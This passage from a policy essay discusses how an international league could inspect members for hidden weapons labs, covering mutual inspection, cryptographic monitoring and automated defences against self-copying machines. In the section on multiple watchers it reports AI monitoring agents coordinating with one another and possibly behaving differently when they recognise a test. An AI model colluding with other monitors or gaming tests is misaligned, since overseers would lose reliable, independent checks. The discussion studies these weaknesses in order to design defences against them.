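None of this is enough to stop a small group with a pathogen. Inoguchi asks how Deudney would prevent nuclear proliferation and terrorism, and Reilly thinks Deudney has trouble imagining an answer to violent private organizations. Two-key rules and separate custody apply to weapons that governments already hold. They can make a stolen warhead useless without parts from another store, but they do not affect a weapon made in a private laboratory. Dispersing reserves may even help small groups by giving them more places to steal from.

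The theory implies that a league must do more than restrain governments. If a few individuals can make weapons that kill people on every continent, violence interdependence extends to individuals across the whole world, and restraints on governments cover only part of it. The American Union could put down the Whiskey Rebellion because it could enforce its laws directly on citizens and call out a force to support its courts. A league would similarly need common laws against making such weapons, enforced directly on individuals, which would make it a federation in that narrow field.

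Concurrent consent could be too slow against a plot that takes only hours to carry out. Members could agree that each must act at once against a suspected weapons laboratory on its own soil, and that a small panel from several countries could order a temporary closure elsewhere. Armed entry without the host's permission would still require wider consent. This would keep the league's most dangerous power restrained, but a government protecting the plotters could use the delay to move them.

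## Having members inspect one another

A member that hides weapons or shelters plotters can defeat any division of armed power, so the other members need a way to see what happens on its territory. They could leave this to a central agency, but then they would have to trust the agency. Or they could inspect one another and monitor the inspectors.

### Cameras that anyone can use

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin describes two near-future cities with tiny cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one city, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, including those in police headquarters and in the room where officers watch the screens. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter in the second city behaves correctly because she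 knows that strangers may be watching.

Brin thinks cameras will spread regardless of the law, because they keep getting smaller and cheaper. He expects privacy laws to restrict ordinary people, while the rich, the police and the technically skilled find ways around them. But a society can still choose who may look through the cameras. He argues that rulers make their worst mistakes when nobody below them can see and criticize what they do, so openness protects freedom only if it extends to the most powerful.

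In centralized surveillance, officials watch citizens who cannot watch them back. Brin adds sousveillance, in which citizens watch the officials and each other. According to a 2013 Econlib essay, Brin thinks liberty depends on the state being accountable rather than weak.

Brin's proposal addresses the danger that watchers will abuse their position, but it does less to stop small groups. He would keep homes private, and a camera on a lamp post cannot show what happens inside a laboratory, so someone would still have to go in.

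### Why looking back may not be enough

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that information is worth more to people who already have power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases for your name or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you nothing comparable. Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent. Doubling what both sides know would then double the value of that information to someone with a power of 1, but multiply it by eight for someone with a power of 3.

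Brin's reply, *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008), is that secrecy amplifies existing power just as shared information does, and that the powerful gain even more from secrets. Free societies have dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against companies, and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaigning organizations. He also asks who would decide who is powerful enough to watch, since the powerful would probably write the definition.

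The two writers agree about watching officials. Schneier describes a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on a music player. The detective had denied under oath that the interrogation took place. Prosecutors then offered the suspect seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges. But Schneier rejects making ordinary people equally visible, which he thinks widens the gap in power. A league could accept his point and still have members inspect one another, by requiring the most openness from its strongest members and from the inspectors.

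Equal access to the pictures would not give everyone an equal ability to use them. Brin counted over 300,000 public cameras in Britain in the late 1990s, which would produce 7.2 million hours of video a day. Watching it all would take 900,000 people, each at one screen for eight hours. AI can now do much of that work, but whoever has the most computing power can analyse the most. Small members would need to share the cost of analysis, much as Brin's citizens pool their influence.

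Brin answers the worry about privacy with an analogy to restaurants. Diners rarely stare at each other because others would notice, but if there were paper screens between the tables, people could peep through holes unseen. Someone watching through a camera is just as hidden, unless the system records who watched and tells the person being watched. Even then, embarrassment restrains only those who care what others think, and it would not protect a member of an unpopular minority from hostile neighbours. These are good reasons for a league to limit mutual inspection to governments, weapons sites and dangerous laboratories.

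### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil revealed that they had secretly learned to enrich uranium. Neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each had reason to wonder whether the other wanted a bomb. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and on 18 July 1991 the two countries created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

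Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check sites in each other's countries. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each country appoints two of the four commissioners who govern the agency and six of its twelve senior staff, and the two top posts alternate between the countries every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries and join the agency only for particular missions.

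In 2024 they carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of facilities. They took 1,581 measurements of nuclear material and applied 1,265 seals. The agency found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. The yearly number of inspections has been fairly steady. ABACC reported 111 in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) and 119 for 2025.

Mutual inspection of a small, well-documented industry needs little staff time. The 2024 inspections took 543 inspector-days, about what two or three people work in a year. More than two-thirds of that time went to Brazil, partly because inspectors had to be present almost continuously while one power station moved its used fuel into dry storage.

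The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) shows that two former rivals can inspect each other for over three decades without a superior authority. It is weaker evidence that such inspections catch cheats, because it has never reported one. It also began under favourable conditions, since Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1852 and both had returned to civilian rule. Two partners might also agree to cheat together, and neither would report it. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes this harder by taking part in the inspections under an agreement in force since 1994.

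### Missile inspections and Open Skies

The United States and the Soviet Union were much more dangerous to each other. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from 1 June 1988, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017).

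Inspectors began by checking each side's declarations. Over 60 days in the summer of 1988, American teams made 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Other inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed. In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie describes how his team at a Soviet test site measured missiles through the open ends of their canisters to confirm that they were SS-20s. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, according to the Federation's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

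The United States and the Soviet Union could each make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, according to the American government's International Information Programs. In all, the United States made 851 inspections at 133 sites, and the Soviet Union and its successors made 540 at 31 sites, by the Acronym Institute's count. But it emerged in 1990 that the inspectors had missed banned SS-23 missiles, which Moscow had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling Washington.

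The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, but the treaty stayed in force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Continuing the inspections might not have prevented this, because the short-notice visits covered only sites the two countries had declared for the old missiles.

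The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at 72 hours' notice. Members made more than 1,500 flights. Any member could obtain copies of the photographs, so countries without spy satellites could see the same pictures as the great powers. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021. The treaty remained in force among the other members, but it no longer covered the two largest nuclear powers.

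The United States lost little by leaving the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights because its satellites already photographed Russia, but its smaller allies had more to lose. A league should expect the same problem, since the members that others most need to inspect will often depend least on shared inspections. Inspections also tend to stop when relations are worst. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

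### How much an inspection can safely reveal

States may refuse inspections even when they have no forbidden weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an inspection thorough enough to prove a country has none may also show how to attack it. Inspectors looking for a hidden warhead at an air base also learn where the fuel is and how well the guards do their job.

In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. The deal has to give the first state enough to make honesty worthwhile. Leaving out the small effect of discounting, secret arming does not pay if

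(a + (1 − a) × d) × R ≥ a × G − c

Here a is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given month, d is the chance that the other side detects it that month, R is the benefit of the deal, G is the advantage the new weapons would bring, and c is the monthly cost of trying. The cheating state loses R if the other side detects the effort. It also loses R if the effort succeeds, because it would then reveal its weapons to gain bargaining power.

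Suppose that R is 10, G is 40 and c is 0.5. The transparency floor is the lowest monthly chance of detection that deters the effort. It is 11 per cent if the effort has a 5 per cent chance of success each month, and 69 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent. Doubling R, which is what a cheat would lose, lowers the 69 per cent floor to 22 per cent. Sanctions that members believe will follow are one way to raise R.

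The security ceiling is the most openness a state can allow before the state inspecting it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If inspectors need a 69 per cent chance of detecting a violation but would learn enough to make an attack attractive at 50 per cent, no agreement can work. If the ceiling is 80 per cent, any chance of detection between 69 and 80 per cent will work. When satellites and spies already provide the minimum chance of detection, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors.

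Coe and Vaynman use the model to explain why some negotiations succeeded and others failed.

| Weapons | Could outsiders check without inspectors? | Would inspections expose secrets? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, ships took years to build in the open | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Air and land forces in the same period | No, civilian planes and recruits could quickly become military | Yes, including Britain's low stocks | No agreement |
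| Missiles in the first SALT talks | Yes, once satellites had improved | Not needed | Agreement without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles in 1987 | No, launchers were small and mobile | Little, after a redesign | INF Treaty with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991–2003 | No, Iraq had hidden them before | Yes, including Saddam Hussein's security | No deal, then war |

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed its own people in the inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full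 inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That is hard to establish, since some American leaders wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, but the case shows that refusing inspectors is poor evidence of guilt.

Negotiators can raise the ceiling, as they did in the INF talks. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet officers in its own weapons factories. It settled for close monitoring of one production plant, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The ceiling therefore depends partly on judgement, and officials may exaggerate the danger of inspections to protect themselves.

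Detecting dangerous biology requires intrusive inspection, because a laboratory is small, it can work quickly, and much of what it does looks like medicine. The Foresight Institute notes that monitoring for nuclear tests hardly intrudes on anyone, since few people have private reasons to do anything resembling one, whereas checking for biological weapons means examining ordinary laboratory work at the scale of molecules. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. But a university laboratory usually holds fewer military secrets than a missile factory, so states may accept more intrusive inspection there. A league could open civilian laboratories to foreign inspectors first and negotiate separately about military ones.

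The limit on inspection also depends on who inspects. Schneier's point about power applies to countries here, since a small state that learns where another keeps its missiles can do little with the knowledge. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party but warn that it may be biased or infiltrated by spies. Encrypted monitoring could reduce what any inspector learns.

### How many watchers are enough

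Having several watchers protects against a careless or corrupt one, provided they do not all fail together. If five members monitor the same laboratory and each independently misses 20 per cent of violations, all five will miss the same violation only 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵). But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that something defeats them all at once, such as a disguise none of them recognizes, the chance that a violation goes undetected rises to about 5 per cent.

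| Number of watchers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with a 1% shared failure | Missed with a 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

With a 5 per cent shared failure, ten watchers do no better than five, and five do slightly worse than two fully independent ones. The league would gain more by fixing the shared weakness than by adding watchers. It also has to keep the existing watchers diligent, since each may relax if it expects the others to notice violations. If all five became careless enough to miss half of violations, about 3 per cent would escape all of them even without a shared failure.

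More watchers also mean more false alarms. If each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an innocent laboratory, the chance of at least one false accusation from the five is about 5 per cent. Requiring two of them to agree cuts this to 0.1 per cent but, again leaving out shared failures, raises the share of missed violations from 0.03 to 0.7 per cent. A sensible compromise is to let any one watcher trigger a second inspection but require two to agree before the league closes the laboratory.

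AI monitors could easily share a major weakness. If five governments each adapted the same model for their own monitoring system, anyone who learned to deceive one system could deceive the rest. Using models from different suppliers would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. The study did not test models on spotting weapons work, so how often a league's monitors would make the same mistakes is unknown.

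AI watchers might also coordinate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had cooperated with one another in July. Separate ownership is therefore not enough to keep watchers independent. Members should check that the systems cannot exchange messages, and each should submit its findings before it sees anyone else's.

A league can measure how often its watchers fail together by planting harmless fake violations. In 100 such tests, five independent watchers would have only about a 3 per cent chance of all missing the same one. If a shared flaw made them all fail 5 per cent of the time, they would almost certainly all miss at least one. The tests cover only tricks that the testers have thought of, and an AI system might behave differently if it recognized a test. At least one watcher should therefore work differently from the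 others, such as a human inspector who compares a laboratory's purchases with what is on its shelves.

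## Limiting what inspectors learn

A police officer who opens a bag to check for a bomb also sees everything else inside. A bomb-sniffing dog lets her check without opening it. *The Future of Surveillance* (Garfinkel, 2018) points out that an ideal dog barks only at explosives, so the officer learns whether the bag contains a bomb and nothing else about its contents. The owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

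Inspections this selective would help states that refuse inspectors for fear they would see too much. Rivals have sometimes done this by simple means. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's satellites see into their missile silos. This revealed enough to confirm that each was keeping its agreements, but little more.

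### Five properties of a controlled flow of information

Structured transparency means revealing an agreed fact to agreed parties and nothing else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the ancient example of the secret ballot, which produces a public result while hiding each person's vote. The paper describes three obstacles. First, anyone who receives information can copy it, so the sender loses control of it. Second, facts come in bundles, as when a doorman checking a customer's age sees every other detail on the driver's licence. Third, a trusted overseer can deal with both problems, but then someone has to watch the overseer, who knows more than anyone else.

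Trask and colleagues divide the task into five properties, which they illustrate with the example of a mailed letter. The last column of the table applies these properties to a search for forbidden pathogens.

| Property | What it guarantees | In a letter | In a laboratory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the data cannot read it | The envelope | The computers that test DNA sequences cannot read them |
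| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the answer to the hidden data | Leaving private matters out of the letter | "No match" does not give away the laboratory's research |
| Input verification | The data come from a trusted source | The signature | The readings come from the agreed sensor |
| Output verification | The processing followed the agreed steps | The wax seal | The computers ran the agreed test on those readings |
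| Flow governance | Nobody can change the use of the data without authority | A safe that only the recipient can open | No state can add a new question on its own |

Privacy and verification usually conflict when people do the checking. A tax auditor, for example, has to read a company's accounts before he can vouch for them. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptography could let him run agreed tests for fraud on accounts he never sees.

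### The cryptographic tools

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden. Suppose three states hold 40, 25 and 10 tonnes of a controlled chemical and want to know only the total. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers whose sum ends in the same two digits as the figure. The first state splits 40 into 17, 93 and 30, which add up to 140. The second splits 25 into 61, 8 and 56, and the third splits 10 into 77, 50 and 83. The first number in each set goes to the first state, the second to the second state and the third to the third. Each state adds up the three numbers assigned to it and announces the last two digits of the sum, which are 55, 51 and 69. These add up to 175, and the last two digits give the total of 75 tonnes.

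No state has seen another's figure, but if the second and third share theirs, they can subtract their combined 35 tonnes from the total and learn that the first has 40. Multiparty computation provides input privacy by hiding each state's figure during the calculation, but it can't ensure output privacy when the result reveals enough to work out a figure.

More complicated questions require the parties to exchange messages more times. Garfinkel describes police who want to know which phones were near all three of a set of bank robberies. They would normally collect tens of thousands of people's records from the nearby phone masts, but a method published in 2014 gives them only the names that appear in all three sets of records. A 2015 paper applied multiparty computation to Estonian tax fraud, to find sales that did not match the buyer's records. Garfinkel believed the government had since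 used it, but the paper itself describes a prototype that the tax board evaluated.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data and return an encrypted answer without being able to read either. The Foresight Institute says some facial-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a picture shows a suspect. Rival states would have to agree on who holds the key, because a state with the whole key could decrypt the data as well as the answer.

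A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads. An inspector has one warhead that she knows is genuine and wants to check that a second is identical, without learning the design. Neutrons pass through each warhead and leave bubbles in a bank of detectors behind it. The host secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles so that a genuine warhead brings them all to the same total. If the second warhead is identical, the inspector sees the same total in every detector and learns nothing about the design.

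The inspector decides at random which bank goes behind which warhead, so a host who loads one bank to suit a fake has only an even chance of getting it through one test and about one chance in a thousand of getting it through ten. Goldston, Glaser and two colleagues tested the idea in 2016, using metal cubes instead of warheads.

Differential privacy protects individuals in published statistics by adding random noise. Adding or removing one person's record then changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, and a count is typically off by about 10. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 5,000 laboratories, but it would hide a single suspicious one. Differential privacy therefore suits routine statistics, such as regional disease counts, better than a search for one plotter.

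### One query among three states

Suppose a laboratory in state A has a machine that makes DNA, and A has agreed with its rivals B and C to check everything the machine makes against a list of forbidden sequences. They want to protect the laboratory's research and also the list, which could guide someone planning an attack. Drexler proposes "multi-key permissions", which require several parties to approve a sensitive step. Combined with multiparty computation, they could work like this:

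1. A sealed sensor in the machine reads the sequence and signs the reading with a key that never leaves the device. All three states hold a matching public key, with which they can check a signature but not forge one.
2. The sensor splits the sequence into three shares, like the tonnages above, and sends one to each state. Even two shares together reveal nothing. It also stores an encrypted copy and gives each state one of the three parts of the key.
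3. Each state already holds one share of the forbidden list. Their computers exchange messages and compare the sequence with the list without putting either back together.
4. If there is no match, the states learn only that the sensor took a reading and that it passed. They then delete their shares.
5. If there is a match, all three receive an alarm naming the laboratory. They still cannot read the sequence unless all three hand over their parts of the key.

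State A might protect a guilty laboratory by refusing to hand over its part. Letting any two parts open the copy would prevent this, but B and C could then secretly combine theirs and read everything A's laboratories had made. Requiring all three parts is safer here because a refusal is visible, and the treaty can allow it to be treated as a failed inspection and followed up by human inspectors. A state that cuts the connection before a check finishes should be treated the same way.

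The states also need to limit how many questions they ask. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million, so a state that could keep changing the list might gradually work out what a laboratory was making. Drexler's other controls include a cap on the number of queries, filters that block some kinds of question, and time limits on access.

### How the NSA dropped ThinThread's protections

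In the late 1990s the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed a system called ThinThread, which had some of these features. It collected communications, looked for suspicious patterns and encrypted Americans' data. According to an account quoted in emptywheel's *NSA Twice Chose to Forgo Privacy Protections in Domestic Data Mining Programs* (2011), the data was to stay encrypted until a court issued a warrant. Gorman (2006) reported in the Baltimore Sun article *NSA rejected system that sifted phone data legally* that ThinThread also monitored analysts automatically to catch misuse. The monitoring was unpopular, and some analysts thought managers would use it to judge their performance.

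Gorman's sources said ThinThread did well in tests in 1998. The NSA's lawyers objected because the agency was then allowed to monitor only overseas communications, and ThinThread would collect domestic ones, even if it encrypted them. ThinThread also competed with Trailblazer, a $1.2 billion programme that the agency's director, Michael Hayden, had started. Hayden vetoed ThinThread's deployment in August 2001, three weeks before the attacks of 11 September, according to Type Investigations (2013). He later said it could not cope with the volume and variety of modern communications.

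After the attacks, the lawyers changed their minds about collecting domestic data. The NSA took ThinThread's analysis software for its new warrantless surveillance programme and left out the encryption and the monitoring of analysts. President Bush's authorization had not required the agency to protect identities, and officials told Gorman that it therefore saw encryption as unnecessary. Two of them said that encryption would have been simple to add, and one said it would have taken minutes. The agency cancelled Trailblazer in 2006.

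Much of this account comes from ThinThread's supporters. Gorman relied on anonymous officials, and the public has seen only a heavily redacted version of the Pentagon inspector general's report. Emptywheel quotes a passage warning that the NSA might be developing a "less capable" system that would take longer and cost more. But The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) concludes that nobody settled whether ThinThread would have worked better than Trailblazer.

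The evidence that the NSA reused the software without the safeguards is stronger, and this reuse matters more to a league. The encryption was supposed to restrain the NSA, but the agency controlled the system and stopped using the encryption in an emergency, even though it had not failed. ThinThread lacked flow governance, which the three-state design supplies by giving parts of the key to governments with opposing interests. Even then, a state could copy the analysis software and run it on its own citizens without the protections. The Foresight Institute similarly argues that any great power that could deploy a restrained monitoring network could also deploy an unrestrained one.

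### Hidden leaks, false readings and disputed triggers

Members of a league can usually see when another member uses force, but the Foresight Institute observes that they cannot see when one secretly passes on information. A private monitoring system must hide the data and also prove that it is not leaking them, a requirement the institute calls "double non-transparency". An audit log records what people ask the system, but it would not show whether officials had combined their parts of the key to the data on another computer. Splitting the key among more states means that more officials would have to conspire to do this.

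A second weakness is that cryptography protects a reading only after the sensor has taken it. A signature shows which device produced the data, but not whether someone gave that device a harmless sample while the real work went on elsewhere. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem, because their automated contracts depend on outside sources, or oracles, for facts about the world. The betting market Augur pays people to report outcomes, and the Foresight Institute says this worked even for disputed bets on the 2020 American election. Activity inside a foreign laboratory is harder to verify this way, because very few people can observe it, whereas anyone could look up the election result.

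The host also has physical access to the sensor, which sits in its own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires such access and uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. A host that stole a signing key this way could sign false readings that every other member would accept. A league should therefore combine several kinds of sensor and keep sending people to check that the sensors are measuring the right thing.

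Members must also agree on what triggers an alarm. If C could secretly add entries to the forbidden list, it could add a harmless sequence from a new vaccine to find out whether a company in A was making it. To prevent this, scientists from all three states would have to approve each entry, so a few people would know the whole list. A zero-knowledge proof could show everyone else that the computers were applying the approved list, as Garfinkel explains in describing Joshua Kroll's work. The list itself could still be a bad one. Trask and colleagues make the same point about structured transparency in general, which enforces whatever rules its designers choose, including harmful ones.

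### The cost of computing on hidden data

Homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multiparty computation needs less computation but many more messages. In 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that a calculation that takes a millisecond on a laptop would take weeks on a server under fully homomorphic encryption. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated a specialized chip, Heracles, that it said was up to 5,000 times faster at such work than its server processors. A speed-up of that size would cut two weeks to about four minutes. That is still far too slow for analysing everyone's video, but it may be acceptable for a few important questions.

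In multiparty computation, the distance between computers can limit speed more than their processing power does. If a message and its reply take 0.15 seconds to cross an ocean, a calculation with 1,000 successive exchanges takes at least two and a half minutes. That is fast enough to check a DNA order before a company ships it. Members could also share the cost of developing the software. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, expect considerable overlap between the software for auditing AI systems, opening them to outside scrutiny and verifying sources.

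An alternative that takes less computation is to let an AI system read the raw data inside a secure computer and report only what the members have agreed to share. Drexler suggests this for detecting domestic threats, and *Defense-favoured coordination* proposes secure AI systems as intermediaries for sensitive negotiations. The AI could work at normal speed, but every member would have to trust the model, the hardware and anyone with physical access to the hardware. Rivals might be more willing to accept this for commercial data than for military secrets.

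Specialized systems can avoid much of the overhead because they perform only one kind of check. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of hazards while keeping both the orders and the list private. In 2024 its developers reported results for 67 million base pairs of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. This is good evidence that private screening can work across rival countries, but the companies took part voluntarily. A government that wanted to hide a weapons programme could make DNA on a machine not connected to the service.

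## Building automated defences that protect without threatening

Screening can reveal preparations for an attack, but someone still has to stop it. A weapon that copies itself might spread before police or soldiers arrive. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed an automated defence called an active shield. It would detect, identify and stop an attack, and its designers would build in limits so that its owners could not use it to attack others.

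Drexler had nanotechnology in mind, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected some of them to copy themselves, as bacteria do. He warned that tough replicators able to feed on most living things could destroy the biosphere within days.

### Why Drexler turned to defence

In chapters 11 and 12 of the book, Drexler first considered a worldwide ban. He thought nobody could verify one, because the research would look much like ordinary chemistry, medicine and computing, and a small laboratory could hide it. A ban in only some countries would leave the lead to others. To impose a ban by conquest, one power would have to disarm states with nuclear weapons and then police every laboratory on Earth, including its own.

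He did not trust a balance of power either. Nuclear arsenals took years to build, so rivals had time to respond, but factories that copied themselves might turn a slight lead into an overwhelming one within days. A balance between states would also not prevent an accident or deter a small group willing to die.

Building defences has usually frightened the neighbours. Drexler observed that a city wall works only if soldiers defend it, and the same soldiers can invade others. He thought automation could separate defence from the ability to invade, because a machine can have fixed limits on what it will fire at.

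### A missile defence that cannot tell the sides apart

Drexler took his example from the argument over President Reagan's plans to defend against nuclear missiles, partly from space. A weapon that can shoot down missiles can usually destroy an opponent's defences too, or stop the opponent from launching anything into orbit, so rivals have reason to see it as a threat.

In Drexler's alternative, sensors report that about a thousand missiles have just taken off, software assesses whether this looks like an attempted first strike, and if it does, interceptors try to destroy the missiles. The system fires only at mass launches, so nobody can use it to blockade space by shooting down individual rockets. Its designers could also make it unable to tell which side had launched, and no general would command it from day to day. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which hinders an attacker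 from either direction.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and both are protected by a shield that stops 95 per cent of any mass launch. Whoever strikes first lands only 50 missiles and leaves the other side with most of its force, so striking first achieves little. If only one country had such a shield, it could land all 1,000 of its missiles and stop most of those fired back, so the shield would make a first strike more tempting.

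The threshold that makes the shield harmless also leaves a gap. A group that stole a single missile could fire it through, and a state could send its missiles in batches just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to one missile would close the gap, but would also give the shield control over every rocket launch on Earth. Drexler's example helps to restrain the strongest members of an order, but not small groups.

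Other countries would also need to know that the limits were real. Drexler suggested that a group of democracies could build the shield and let other nations inspect its designs, parts and production, or that rivals could build it together. Inspection would have to continue after deployment, because an owner who could update the software could remove the limits overnight. The US National Security Agency dropped ThinThread's privacy protections with little difficulty.

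### The race against a replicator

A replicator that starts at one gram needs about 50 doublings to reach a billion tonnes. That takes 50 hours at one doubling an hour, or 50 days at one a day. Halfway through, after 25 doublings, it weighs only about 34 tonnes, less than a loaded lorry. The table shows how much time remains when a shield first detects it.

| Mass when the shield notices | Doublings so far | Time left at one an hour | Time left at one a day |
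|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 10 | 40 hours | 40 days |
| 1 tonne | 20 | 30 hours | 30 days |
| 1,000 tonnes | 30 | 20 hours | 20 days |
| 1 million tonnes | 40 | 10 hours | 10 days |

The defenders also need enough machines in place. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, gave a simple condition for holding a population of replicators steady:

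mass of defenders ≥ mass of replicators × (time to destroy one ÷ time for one to copy itself)

If copying takes an hour and a defender needs six minutes to find and destroy a replicator, 100 tonnes of defenders can hold back 1,000 tonnes of replicators. They must therefore start work within 30 hours of the release. Ten times as many defenders would extend that deadline by only 3.3 hours, so money is usually better spent on detecting the replicator sooner.

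Freitas thought defenders would have other advantages while the replicators were still multiplying. Defenders could build and position their machines in advance. Those machines would not need to copy themselves, while the replicators would have to multiply and hide at the same time. Destroying a complicated machine also generally takes less effort than building one. If the replicators stopped copying themselves and turned to destruction, only the advantage of preparing in advance would remain in full.

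### How much warning the heat would give

Nobody has built a free-living replicator of the kind Drexler feared, so estimates of its speed are theoretical. Freitas put the shortest plausible time for one to copy itself at about 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them, replicators that fast could consume everything alive in a few hours.

Waste heat would limit how fast replicators could spread. Freitas assumed that turning living matter into machines would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the world holds roughly five trillion tonnes of living matter. A faster spread would heat the world more, and replicators that worked too fast would boil or burn the living matter they consume. He calculated that a spread slow enough to warm the world by only about 4°C would take roughly 20 months. He chose 4°C because he thought climate monitoring would immediately detect a change of that size.

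In a faster scenario, the average surface temperature rises to 27°C. The replicators multiply freely until they weigh about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. From then on the heat holds them back, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. (The two figures are not quite comparable. The 20 months matches the last doubling alone in Freitas's calculations, so the slow spread should take a little over three years on the same basis as the seven months.)

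Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing list reply, found the slow scenario absurd because people would notice the loss of a city long before they noticed the rise in temperature. But once people had noticed the replicators, slow growth would no longer help them avoid detection. If the replicators grew fast enough to heat the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take only about 12 days on Freitas's figures.

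Finney also doubted the energy assumption. Someone who wanted to avoid detection would try to waste as little heat as possible, and plants already do better than Freitas's machines, using about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they absorb. The warning time shrinks in proportion to the energy used per kilogram. At 10 megajoules, the seven months become about three weeks. At 0.1 megajoules, which Drexler thought possible in theory, they become less than six hours. Freitas's paper did not reply to these points, though it did note that no known design came near such efficiency. A league could not rely on months of warning, because that estimate assumes inefficient machines.

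An airborne replicator could be quicker still. Freitas imagined specks about half a thousandth of a millimetre across that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from air. They could block out the sun worldwide in two days, and a shield that detected the sky dimming by 1 per cent would have about three and a half hours left. Air monitors as sensitive as those in computer-chip factories might detect the specks at one hundred-millionth of their final amount, leaving about 14 hours.

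His remedy for the airborne specks was a net of fine mesh around the whole Earth. Machines that do not copy themselves would launch from a million sites, about one per town, with 88 kilograms of machines at each, and carry the net down through the air. The first sweep would take 24 hours, too long to prevent the darkness. But once the specks shade one another, they can no longer multiply exponentially and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, so the net could still clear them in time. A country that refused to host launch sites would leave a hole in the net above its territory, and specks could drift from there over its neighbours.

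Freitas recommended several kinds of monitoring that could start before anyone built a replicator:

- Satellites with infrared cameras would watch the whole surface for artificial hot spots.
- Sampling teams, and later tiny machines, would check soil, sea and air for replicators directly, since a slow spread might give off too little heat for a satellite to notice.
- A research programme would simulate attacks and work out how defenders could tell friendly machines from hostile ones.

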